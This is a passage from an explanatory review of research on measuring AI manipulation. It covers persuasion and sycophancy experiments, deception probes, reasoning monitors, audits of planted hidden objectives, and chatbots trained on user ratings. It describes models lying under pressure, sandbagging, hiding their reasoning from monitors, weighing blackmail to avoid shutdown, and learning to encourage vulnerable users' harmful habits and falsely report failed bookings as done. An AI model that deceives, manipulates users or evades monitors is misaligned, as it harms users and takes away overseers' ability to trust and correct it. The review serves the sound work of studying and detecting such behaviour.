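4. She decided whether to act on it, by making a commitment and by giving up or risking some money.

Half of the people who talked to Gemini got a version told to pursue a hidden goal using manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear. The other half got a version with a hidden goal but no instruction to use such cues, and it was told not to invent facts or deceive anyone.

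The researchers measured changes in belief according to where each participant started. If she started on the opposite side from the model, they checked whether she crossed the midpoint of the scale. If she started neutral or on the model's side, they checked whether she moved at least half of the remaining distance to the model's end of the scale. For the change to count, someone who began at 40 and talked to a model that opposed the policy therefore had to finish at 20 or lower.

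Participants could show commitment by signing a petition or asking to consult a financial or health adviser. The monetary options were to donate part of their bonus to a campaign group, stake a small extra sum on their investment plan, or give up some of the bonus for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

The results are odds ratios. In the finance experiments, 327 people reversed their preference after talking to the version told to manipulate and 175 did not, giving odds of 327/175, or about 1.87. Among people who read cards instead, the odds were 153/282, or about 0.54. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.44. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model did no better than the cards. In each cell below, the first number is for the version told to manipulate and the second is for the version given only a goal. An asterisk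 marks a statistically significant difference between the two versions.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53* | 1.04 / 0.73* |
| Belief reversed | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79* |
| Commitment | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

### More manipulative cues, similar outcomes

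A second language model searched the policy conversations for eight cues, including appeals to guilt, false promises and pressure to conform. It found at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of replies when Gemini was told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when Gemini was given only a goal, with no instruction to manipulate.

The first version used these cues more than three times as often, but it did not do significantly better on any of the four policy outcomes. It did better on three of the twelve outcomes, all in finance and health, where the researchers did not count cues.

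Akbulut and colleagues conclude that developers need to measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics (its propensity) separately from how far it changes people's beliefs and behaviour (its efficacy). If manipulative cues reliably predicted changes in belief, a developer could test a model before release by counting them instead of running human trials, which are slow and expensive.

The experiments could have missed a modest effect of the extra cues. About 49 per cent of the policy participants who could reverse their opinion did so with the first version and 46 per cent with the second. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference, calculated from the published counts, runs from −3 to +9 percentage points. Many people in the second group also met some manipulation. If cues appeared independently in each reply, about 37 per cent of the second group's five-reply conversations would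 have contained at least one, compared with 84 per cent in the first group.

The cue counts are also uncertain. The judge model agreed with experts on about 95 per cent of clear examples, but it agreed with human raters on only 57 per cent of a deliberately difficult set.

Akbulut and colleagues also checked which cues correlated with which outcomes. People exposed to appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position. Those exposed to attacks on an out-group, or to attempts to make them distrust the people around them, changed their beliefs more.

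Banning the second kind of cue and permitting the first would be premature on this evidence. The researchers did not assign the cues at random, and Gemini may have used guilt mainly when a participant was already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped. They present the correlations as exploratory and did not correct them for the number of tests. An experiment that instructed the model to use one randomly chosen cue in each conversation would give much better evidence.

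### Changed opinions and harm

None of the four outcomes measures harm. A participant who moves from 40 to 75 on high-speed rail may have heard a good argument, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy". No one can say whether a person was right to prefer one invented fund to another. The researchers would have needed a known truth to apply a test based on beliefs, a best option for one based on decisions, or some later consequence for one based on welfare.

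The choice of baseline also affects the results. The odds ratios compare Gemini with one-sided cards, not with the absence of influence. The health cards contained invented reviews from a focus group and changed more minds than the cards on the other two subjects, which may partly explain why Gemini looks weak there. After talking to the version given only a goal, 50 per cent of eligible participants strengthened their belief, compared with 58 per cent of card readers. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less helpful on health, possibly because its safety training made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

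A developer therefore can't assume that a model which has little effect in conversations about health will have little effect in conversations about money. The evidence that effects vary by country is weaker, because the comparisons between countries pooled people who read cards with people who talked to Gemini. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in 5 of 12. Indian participants signed, donated and changed their minds at different rates, but they might have done so whatever they read. The policies and sums of money also varied by country.

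In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often than participants from the other countries but were more willing to make commitments and spend money. An auditor who recorded only beliefs would therefore have ranked the countries differently from one who recorded only actions.

### Checking the model's facts

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring damage to people's beliefs by checking whether language models' claims were true. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and afterwards, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

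Facts and evidence were the most persuasive. Models told to focus on information moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling stories or appealing to people's moral values moved opinions less.

The extra claims were less reliable. When told to concentrate on information, the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an effect of 15.9 points. About 30 per cent of its claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent across all conditions.

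However, the false claims were probably not what changed people's minds. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. An auditor who measured only opinions would have missed the false claims, and a filter that removed them might have left most of the change in opinion in place.

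The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy may also be disappearing. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a newer chatbot that made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the earlier experiments, yet 95.7 per cent of its claims passed the accuracy threshold. The paper attributes most of the chatbot's persuasive effect to something other than inaccurate claims. This was a single model, but the result suggests that auditors will learn less and less from fact-checking about how far a model can change people's opinions.

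These measurements can also help people who want to manipulate others. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicted how much each possible reply would change a participant's opinion. They had this model choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, which made two open models about 2.3 points more persuasive and their claims about 2.2 percentage points less accurate. The smaller one, which could run on a laptop, became at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. If an auditor publishes detailed records of what worked on participants, others may be able to use them to train a more persuasive model.

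### Scoring decisions

Political opinions have no agreed right answer, so *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used problems that do. Each of the 233 participants considered three financial or three emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying an unnecessarily elaborate product or blaming oneself for a conflict. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an assistant.

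One assistant had instructions to benefit the user, another had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and a third had the same hidden goal and a list of psychological tactics. The table gives the percentage of cases in which participants switched to a harmful option or to the best one.

| Assistant | To a harmful option, financial | To a harmful option, emotional | To the best option, financial | To the best option, emotional |
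|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3 | 12.8 | 31.7 | 28.2 |
| Hidden goal | 61.4 | 42.3 | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6 | 41.5 | 4.4 | 13.0 |

The paper's abstract gives 35.8 and 62.3 per cent for the first two financial figures instead of 28.3 and 61.4. This is a careless error, but the gap is large in both sets of numbers.

The tactics made little difference to people's choices, just as the extra cues made little difference in the DeepMind policy experiments. With only about 40 people in each group, though, a small effect from the tactics would have been hard to detect. Both studies suggest that a model with a hidden goal can achieve much of its influence on people without conspicuous tactics. This is a concern for any safeguard that relies on a list of banned tactics.

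Even with the neutral assistant, people switched to a harmful option in more than a quarter of financial cases, so only the difference between the groups can be attributed to the manipulative assistants.

Asking participants about the assistant would not have adequately replaced this comparison. In the financial scenarios, 87 per cent of those who talked to the assistant with a hidden goal considered it helpful, and only 13 per cent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. All the decisions in the study were hypothetical, which is a weakness that the DeepMind experiments partly avoid.

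### Flattery and apologies

Users' satisfaction is a particularly poor guide when a model flatters them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. Their 2025 preprint reported that the models also sided with the user in 51 per cent of a set of disputes where readers of an online forum had judged the user to be in the wrong.

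The published study includes three experiments with 2,405 people. The preprint covers two of them, with 1,604 people, in more detail. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read either an AI reply that supported them or one that agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 participants recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

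After the live conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how much they were in the right. Their willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship was half a point (10 per cent) lower, and in the imagined dispute it was 28 per cent lower. Participants still rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that neither a machine-like tone nor a statement that the reply came from an AI reduced the effect.

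A developer who measured the effects of these conversations by user ratings would have concluded that flattery helped. Developers often use the same ratings as the reward in training, so a flaw in the ratings can distort both the measure and the incentive.

The other group talked to a model that declined to take their side, rather than to a friend or to nobody, so some of the gap may come from that model making people more willing to apologize than they would otherwise have been. The researchers also chose ambiguous conflicts for the live conversations and had no independent account of what had happened, so some participants may have been right not to apologize. Finally, they measured what people intended to do, whereas an auditor would want to know whether anybody apologized.

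### Conversations outside the laboratory

Experiments with paid volunteers can't show how often such things happen in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for signs that a conversation might disempower the user, using a method designed to protect users' privacy. For example, Claude might endorse a user's belief that others are persecuting him, confidently judge the morals of someone it has heard about from only one side, or write a whole personal message that the user apparently sends word for word.

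Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations overall, though the rate was substantially higher for subjects such as relationships. At the overall rate, an experiment with 7,000 ordinary conversations would contain at most about seven severe cases. The 1.5 million conversations could still include more than a thousand, and millions of people use such assistants.

Sharma and colleagues also found that the potential for disempowerment had increased over time, and that users rated conversations more favorably when that potential was greater. The finding about ratings agrees with the sycophancy experiments and comes from people who had chosen to use the assistant for their own purposes.

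The word "potential" matters because a transcript shows what Claude wrote and sometimes how the user reacted, but not what she would have done otherwise. Someone who sends a message that Claude wrote may have lost a chance to speak for herself, or may have finally had a conversation she had avoided for years. The rising trend is similarly hard to interpret. Claude may have changed, but people may also have started bringing it more personal problems.

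### Serious harm and slow harm

Researchers can't ethically set out to cause serious harm. Akbulut and colleagues used small sums and fictitious products, and Sabour and colleagues excluded people whose physical or mental health might make them vulnerable to distress. Cheng and colleagues chose relatively low-stakes conflicts. These precautions are right, but they mean the experiments mostly measure mild influence on people who can withstand it.

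This makes the significant-harm requirement in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act hard to apply. A regulator would have to argue that small effects in a trial imply large ones in real life, or wait for evidence such as the British coroner's finding about the recommender system.

Harm that builds up slowly is also hard to measure. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month and found that between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's original effect remained, which is a lot for one short conversation about politics. But we can infer little from this about the emotional-support chatbots that worry Krook, which a user may talk to every evening. Repeated small influences might add up, or the user might learn to discount what the chatbot tells her, and measuring the effect of a single conversation can't show which.

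### A vulnerable 2 per cent

As with the budgeting assistant, an average can hide severe harm to a few people. Suppose a companion chatbot has no effect on 98 per cent of its users but worsens the mood of the other 2 per cent, which was the share of vulnerable users in one experiment on training with user feedback. Suppose their mood falls by half a standard deviation, where the standard deviation measures how much mood normally varies from person to person. Psychologists usually regard an effect of that size as moderate, but the average effect across all users is only 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 standard deviations.

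A researcher who wants to detect an average difference of d standard deviations between two equal groups needs roughly this many people in each:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The figure 1.96 corresponds to testing at the 5 per cent level, which limits false alarms to one in twenty when there is no effect. The figure 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, the chance of detecting a real effect. With d = 0.01, n is about 157,000 per group, so the study would need about four times as many participants as Hackenburg and colleagues' three experiments combined.

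Counting severe cases instead of averaging moods doesn't make the effect easier to detect. If moods follow a bell curve and the researcher counts only people more than two standard deviations below the mean, the chatbot raises their share from about 2.28 to 2.36 per cent. Detecting that difference would take roughly 460,000 people per group.

The problem is much easier if the researcher knows who is vulnerable. Detecting an effect of half a standard deviation takes only about 63 people per group, and she could find 126 vulnerable people by screening about 6,300. But she would need a questionnaire that identified them, and perhaps nobody knows in advance what makes a person vulnerable to a particular chatbot. She would also be recruiting the people an ethics committee would be most reluctant to let her expose to the chatbot.

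A company with millions of users could run the larger trial. It could randomly assign users to two versions that it was willing to release anyway and compare them over several months, so it wouldn't have to build a harmful chatbot. An outside auditor couldn't do this without the company's cooperation. The company would also have to ask users how they were doing, including those who had stopped using the product, because the clicks and ratings it already collects could make the more harmful version look better.

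## Can an AI system's aims be measured?

An auditor who can't enrol hundreds of thousands of people in a study could examine the companion chatbot itself. If it is trying to keep lonely users talking, she might find evidence before release. The behavioural test of intention, which fixes an outcome and checks whether the behaviour changes, takes many runs to check each suspected aim, so researchers have looked for aims in a model's internal activity and in the reasoning it writes down. They have also planted objectives in models to see whether auditors can find them.

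### How a probe works

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which it revises at every layer of its network. A probe is a small classifier that reads those numbers. To build one for deception, researchers take five steps:

1. They collect conversations and label each one honest or deceptive.
2. They run the model on these conversations and record its internal activity h at one or more layers.
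3. They fit weights w and a constant b so that the score σ(w·h + b) comes out near 1 for the deceptive conversations and near 0 for the honest ones. As before, σ turns a sum into a probability.
4. They choose a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm.
5. They test the probe on conversations that played no part in the fitting.

Researchers usually measure a probe's success by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen deceptive example higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

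In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, trained probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes how they then tested the probes on cases where a model deceived without being instructed to. In one scenario, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip against company policy, its boss asks whether it had inside information. This is the right kind of test for an auditor, because the shop's assistant may hurry its customers without being instructed to.

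### From one kind of lie to another

Later tests found that probes often work well on the kind of deception they were trained on but much less well on other kinds. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports that transferred probes reached AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.706 on two versions of the insider-trading scenario, but only 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in a test. Probes trained on examples from the same scenarios reached between 0.869 and 0.950, so the model's activity contained the information, but the transferred probes had learned the wrong pattern.

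Sycophancy seems to be a particular problem. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), every probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of lie, but probes trained on sycophantic lies failed on ordinary ones. Sycophantic lies also looked less like other lies after the models were trained as chat assistants than before. A single probe trained on every kind of lie worked well on all of them, but this helps only if the developer has examples of each kind.

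*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and recommends matching the probe to the expected type of deception. Like a list of banned tactics, probes chosen this way may miss a tactic nobody has thought of.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tried to get round this with more varied data. They trained larger probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. On a benchmark where AI agents secretly pursue a second task, their best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987. The best monitor that read only the agents' actions reached 0.977 and cost far more to run.

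Their most interesting test used two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal, though one of them did have it. The researchers removed the written reasoning so that no reader could tell from the transcripts which model was lying. The probe still separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. An earlier study had found probes ineffective in this setting, so other groups need to repeat the result.

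A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8 per cent of deceptive cases when the researchers allowed false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, and 18.9 per cent when they allowed 1 per cent. Suppose a company checks a million one-turn conversations, of which 1,000 are deceptive. At the 2 per cent setting, the probe would catch about 570 of them and also flag about 20,000 honest conversations, so fewer than 3 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

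The same experiment gives a reason to doubt that such a probe measures aims at all. Google's Gemini had produced the deceptive transcripts, but the probe read the activity of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed them, so it can't have detected Gemini's intention. GLM may simply have recognised signs of deception in the text, as a human reader might.

### The labelling problem

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) explains why better engineering alone won't settle whether an AI system's aims can be measured. To show that a detector finds intentional deception, researchers need examples they know are intentional and equally misleading examples they know are not. But to label an example, they must first establish what the model believed and was trying to achieve, which is what they wanted the detector for.

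A dog whines at the door as though it needs the toilet, then runs out to play. It may be trying to make its owner believe something false, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who obviously doesn't believe it, the second explanation becomes more likely. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, would act differently if he thought his opponent wouldn't fall for it.

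Smith and colleagues apply this to the loan model from the MONA experiments, which conveyed applicants' nationality through the tone of its summaries. The model might have been planning to get information past the monitor, or it might have acquired a reflex to describe some nationalities more critically, without any representation of why this was rewarded. They think the reflex is more likely in such a narrow task, but say that finding out would take a proper investigation. Without one, labelling the summaries "intentional deception" in a training set would be a guess.

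Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is trying to deceive. Researchers often get a model to say false things by placing it in a story, but the model may treat the story as fiction and, like an actor on stage, not be trying to deceive anyone. Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, it was very hard to convince Gemini otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen may have been sincere.

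A model may not lie even when explicitly told to. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that 29 to 41 per cent of the "deceptive" examples in one dataset may contain no deception, because the model gave the correct answer anyway.

People avoid this circularity with animals because they have a fair idea of what an animal wants. If we know a dog wants food, we can tell from its actions where it believes the food is. With a language model, both the beliefs and the wants are uncertain, and a conversation includes few actions to check its words against. Smith and colleagues suggest changing the model's situation in small ways and watching how it responds. The behavioural test does this, so it could supply labels for a probe, though they would take a lot of work to produce and be as uncertain as the test.

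Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid much of the problem of measuring aims by training probes to detect statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose in making them. In most of their training examples, the transcript shows what is true. If a tool has just reported three hundred pairs of boots and the assistant writes that two remain, a labeller doesn't need to know the assistant's motives.

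### Honesty under pressure

The MASK benchmark also compares statements with beliefs, but it needs no access to the inside of the model. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, wanted to separate honesty from accuracy, because a model that knows more facts will score better on a test of true answers even if it lies as readily as before. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a fact with a known answer, and the test has three steps:

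1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance by asking for publicity material that the truth would spoil. Its answer is the statement, S.
2. Neutral questions ask about the same fact several times. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief, B.
3. A second model extracts the answers, and a program compares them with each other and with the truth, T.

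The model lies if S differs from B, and it is inaccurate if B differs from T. Applied to a pair of boots that leaks, the test would give these results:

| Asked neutrally | Under pressure to sell | Result |
|---|---|---|
| They leak | They leak | Accurate and honest |
| They leak | They are waterproof | Accurate but lying |
| They are waterproof | They are waterproof | Inaccurate but honest |
| They leak | Changes the subject | Accurate and evasive, which doesn't count as a lie |

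Among models from early 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63 per cent of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but, if anything, less honest. These models are now old, but the results show why a developer shouldn't treat a test of factual knowledge as evidence of honesty.

MASK doesn't measure why a model lied. Ren and colleagues define lying as requiring an intent to be believed, but they build that intent into the scenarios rather than checking for it in each answer. In one scenario, a guard reassures the US president about a security breach. Smith and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered it in the style of a novel and described the guard's posture. When they asked the model who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

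### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this chain of thought can include a plain statement of purpose. A monitor, usually another model, reads the reasoning and the answer and flags anything suspicious for a person to review. Suppose the nervous traveller's assistant reasons, "If I begin with the crashes, she will probably book the train, which pays us more." The reviewer then has good evidence of an aim, even though everything the traveller reads is true.

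Smith and colleagues accept that such statements usually settle how to label a case. Reasoning that mentions no bad purpose doesn't settle it, because models don't always write down what determined their answer. Current models still have difficulty carrying out complicated plans without writing them down, so reading their reasoning is probably more informative about long schemes than about a single well-placed compliment.

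The method may also be becoming less useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, the model's safety report, as describing a "substantial decrease".

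OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. The decrease therefore doesn't show that Astra has worse aims, but an auditor who finds nothing suspicious in Astra's reasoning now has less reason to be reassured. OpenAI calls for auditing techniques that go beyond reading the model's reasoning.

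Training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can make that reasoning less informative. A company that wants to use the reasoning as evidence of the model's aims therefore has a reason not to reward the model for how its reasoning looks.

### Audits of planted objectives

Another way to check a method is to test it on a model whose hidden objective is already known. One group trains the model to pursue the objective and not to admit it. Auditors who don't know the objective then investigate the model, and the first group marks their answers. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues did this with a model trained to believe that the programs scoring its answers had certain biases, such as giving recipes higher scores if they included chocolate. The model catered to those biases and concealed this. Some auditing teams could only converse with the model, and others could examine its internal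 activity.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned this exercise into a benchmark with 56 models and 14 planted behaviours, including flattery and emotional bonding with the user. The auditor, an AI agent (Claude Haiku 4.5), questioned a model at length and then submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any of them was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its attempts when it used only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58 per cent. Tools that read or altered internal activity did less well, and one meant to push the target towards honesty reduced success to 22.3 per cent.

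Flattery and emotional bonding were among the easiest behaviours to find, because the models displayed them in ordinary replies. This is encouraging for detecting crude manipulation by companion chatbots. Deference to users was harder to find. The agent found it in 17 of 64 attempts through ordinary conversation, and in 41 when it could read summaries of longer test conversations.

Models trained on documents describing a behaviour were much easier to audit than models trained on examples of it. An AI shop assistant that picked up false urgency from old sales copy would have learned it from examples, so auditing it would probably be more like the harder cases.

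Planting objectives in a model makes the labelling problem easier but does not solve it. The designers know what they trained the model to do, but the training may have produced a habit rather than an aim. A model that flatters everyone might have no purpose in doing so. AuditBench scores whether the auditor identified the behaviour, which is useful to know whether or not the model has an aim.

### Words the model is disposed to say

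In July 2026 researchers published a method that comes closer to reading aims directly. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. It translates a model's internal activity into words that the model is inclined to say, now or later, even if it never says them:

1. At a given layer, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in the activity h would change the activity at the final layer, for the current word and every later one.
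2. They average this over a thousand varied prompts. The average is a matrix J, which captures the general effect of the activity and not its effect in one particular conversation.
3. To read a new conversation, they multiply its activity by J and apply the model's own last step, W, which gives every word in its vocabulary a score: softmax(W · norm(J·h)). Here "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities.
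4. They look at the highest-ranked words.

They tried the lens on the model that Marks and colleagues had trained. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the 25 highest-ranked words at the start of the model's answers, even when it was asked to multiply 17 by 23. They never appeared in a comparison model without the planted objective. An auditor could have noticed this without knowing what to look for.

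However, a word that appears in the lens does not necessarily reflect an aim. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that the executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "threatening", as well as "fake" and "fictional". The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. The lens apparently showed an option that the model had recognised but did not take, and a safeguard that reacted to "leverage" would have blocked a harmless assistant.

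When the researchers suppressed the model's representations of words such as "fake", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Recognising the test had therefore been one reason it behaved well. The same could be true of an assistant that an auditor tests on simulated customers, so good behaviour in a simulation is weaker evidence of good aims.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and that it might miss a well-practised behaviour. A sales habit reinforced many times in training could be an example.

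Developers have started to use such tools on their own models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes trying several as practical aids in its alignment assessment. One is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into components, called features, that researchers then label. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the later system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an automated search of training transcripts flagged an episode in which a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active.

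The Mythos Preview card gives reason to be cautious about such labels. In its chapter on the model's welfare, Anthropic explains that its emotion probes respond to any character in the text, including the user and fictional people. Features for concealment became active when the model wrote about performing contentment, and may have reflected only the topic. Likewise, a feature for manipulation could become active because a user describes a manipulative boyfriend.

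"Manipulation" can also refer to misconduct other than the kind of influence that a safeguard for the nervous traveller needs to detect. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' cases, the word appeared in the lens while a model was falsifying performance figures.

### Manipulating with true statements

Most of these tools are designed to detect lies, but the traveller's assistant told none, since the six crashes it described were real. Hollinsworth and colleagues state that they don't aim to detect deceptive intent or statements that are true but misleading, and MASK leaves out lies of omission. *AgentDecept* also includes concealment and equivocation. When these were added, the share of cases caught at the looser setting fell from 56.8 to 35.9 per cent, and most of the examples were still false statements.

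When an AI misleads someone with true statements, a follow-up question might elicit a lie that a probe can detect. Hollinsworth and colleagues do something similar with agents. After each action, they ask whether the agent did anything the user hadn't requested, supply the answers "yes" and "no" in turn, and compare the probe's scores. An auditor could ask the traveller's assistant whether it chose the crashes to put her off flying. If it did, "no" would be a false statement about its own purpose, and the results with hidden goals suggest that a probe might detect the falsehood.

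This would work only if the model represents its purpose. An assistant that lists crashes because travel articles often do could truthfully answer "no".

The auditor also has to test for the right aim, because even a tutor or an honest travel assistant tries to change what someone believes. A detector would have to distinguish the aim of helping the traveller judge the risk from the aim of getting her onto a train regardless of the risk.

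Researchers do not appear to have published a validated test for manipulative aims in this sense. The experiment with two identical denials suggests how to build one. Developers could train one travel assistant to inform people and another with the hidden goal of selling train tickets, then collect conversations in which both give the same accurate answer about flying. A detector that could tell the two assistants apart would be responding to something other than the words. It would then have to pass the same test on tactics and products that were not in its training data, and on assistants that had learned to sell from reward alone, without anyone deliberately giving them that goal.

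## Does changing the incentive change the behaviour?

Some researchers have trained models that learned to manipulate from reward alone. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) rewarded a small language model for pleasing users. Its developer had already trained the model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to behave safely. Other language models played the users, because repeatedly releasing such a chatbot to real people would have been expensive and ethically questionable.

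Each round of training had four steps:

1. The chatbot talked to simulated users about their problems.
2. The model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as if users had given them a thumbs-up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as if they had given them a thumbs-down.
4. Training made replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely.

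| Setting | What the user brought | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A strong wish to go on drinking, stealing, gambling or the like | To encourage the habit and leave out its dangers |
| Booking | A request for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, which the booking tool always failed to book | To say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Doubts about trying something risky, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
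| Politics | A question that revealed the user's opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was thinking of selling medicine from her workplace to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice.

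Three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model learned similar behaviour, and so did Llama under a second training method, so the result isn't specific to one model or algorithm, though it does depend on how the users were simulated. In the advice setting, for example, simulated users who did the risky thing enjoyed it and then rated the chatbot more highly. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of this setup are unrealistic. They claim only that such behaviour can emerge, and make no claim about how often it would.

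### Two users in a hundred

Most people who ask for help with their drinking would object if a chatbot told them to drink more, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with mostly sensible users. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to those users while treating the others properly.

Suppose that encouraging a harmful habit earns +1 from a vulnerable user and −1 from anyone else, and that a sensible reply earns 0. These numbers are simpler than the experiment's ratings, but they show why training favours targeting:

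- Manipulating everyone earns 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × (−1) = −0.96 on average.
- Manipulating nobody earns 0.
- Manipulating only the vulnerable users earns +1 on each of them, or 0.02 on average.

The last policy has the highest average rating, but that is only 0.02 above an honest chatbot's, so a developer who watched the averages would hardly notice the difference.

To follow that policy, the chatbot has to tell vulnerable users from the rest. If the probability that a user is vulnerable is q, manipulating her earns an average reward of q − (1 − q), which is positive only when q is above one half. When 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, a single clue raises q above one half only if it is more than 49 times as common among vulnerable users as among the rest.

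The experiment gave the chatbot very good clues about which users were vulnerable, since their profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. In follow-up tests where half the users were vulnerable, the chatbot also learned from an arbitrary clue, manipulating users who liked red and treating those who liked blue properly. It learned this faster than it had with the descriptions of gullibility, perhaps because those descriptions made it more careful.

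When the two groups' profiles and opening messages were identical, the chatbot could tell them apart only from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 per cent of conversations with other users. With only 2 per cent of users vulnerable, the same rates would give an average reward of 0.02 × 0.75 − 0.98 × 0.20, or about −0.18, so training would push the chatbot to be more selective.

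Real conversations contain clues about which users are vulnerable. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 rate users' vulnerability from single transcripts, and it found markers of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. Across their classifications, more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one severity level of a human's. Vulnerable people won't necessarily reward manipulation, but a chatbot trained on user ratings could learn which of them do.

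### Safety training and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies that left the reward in place. First, they mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training. This did little to reduce harmful encouragement in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up 75 per cent of the data.

Second, they had GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions, including one with a written list of principles and one that trained the chatbot against the rejected conversations. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every setting.

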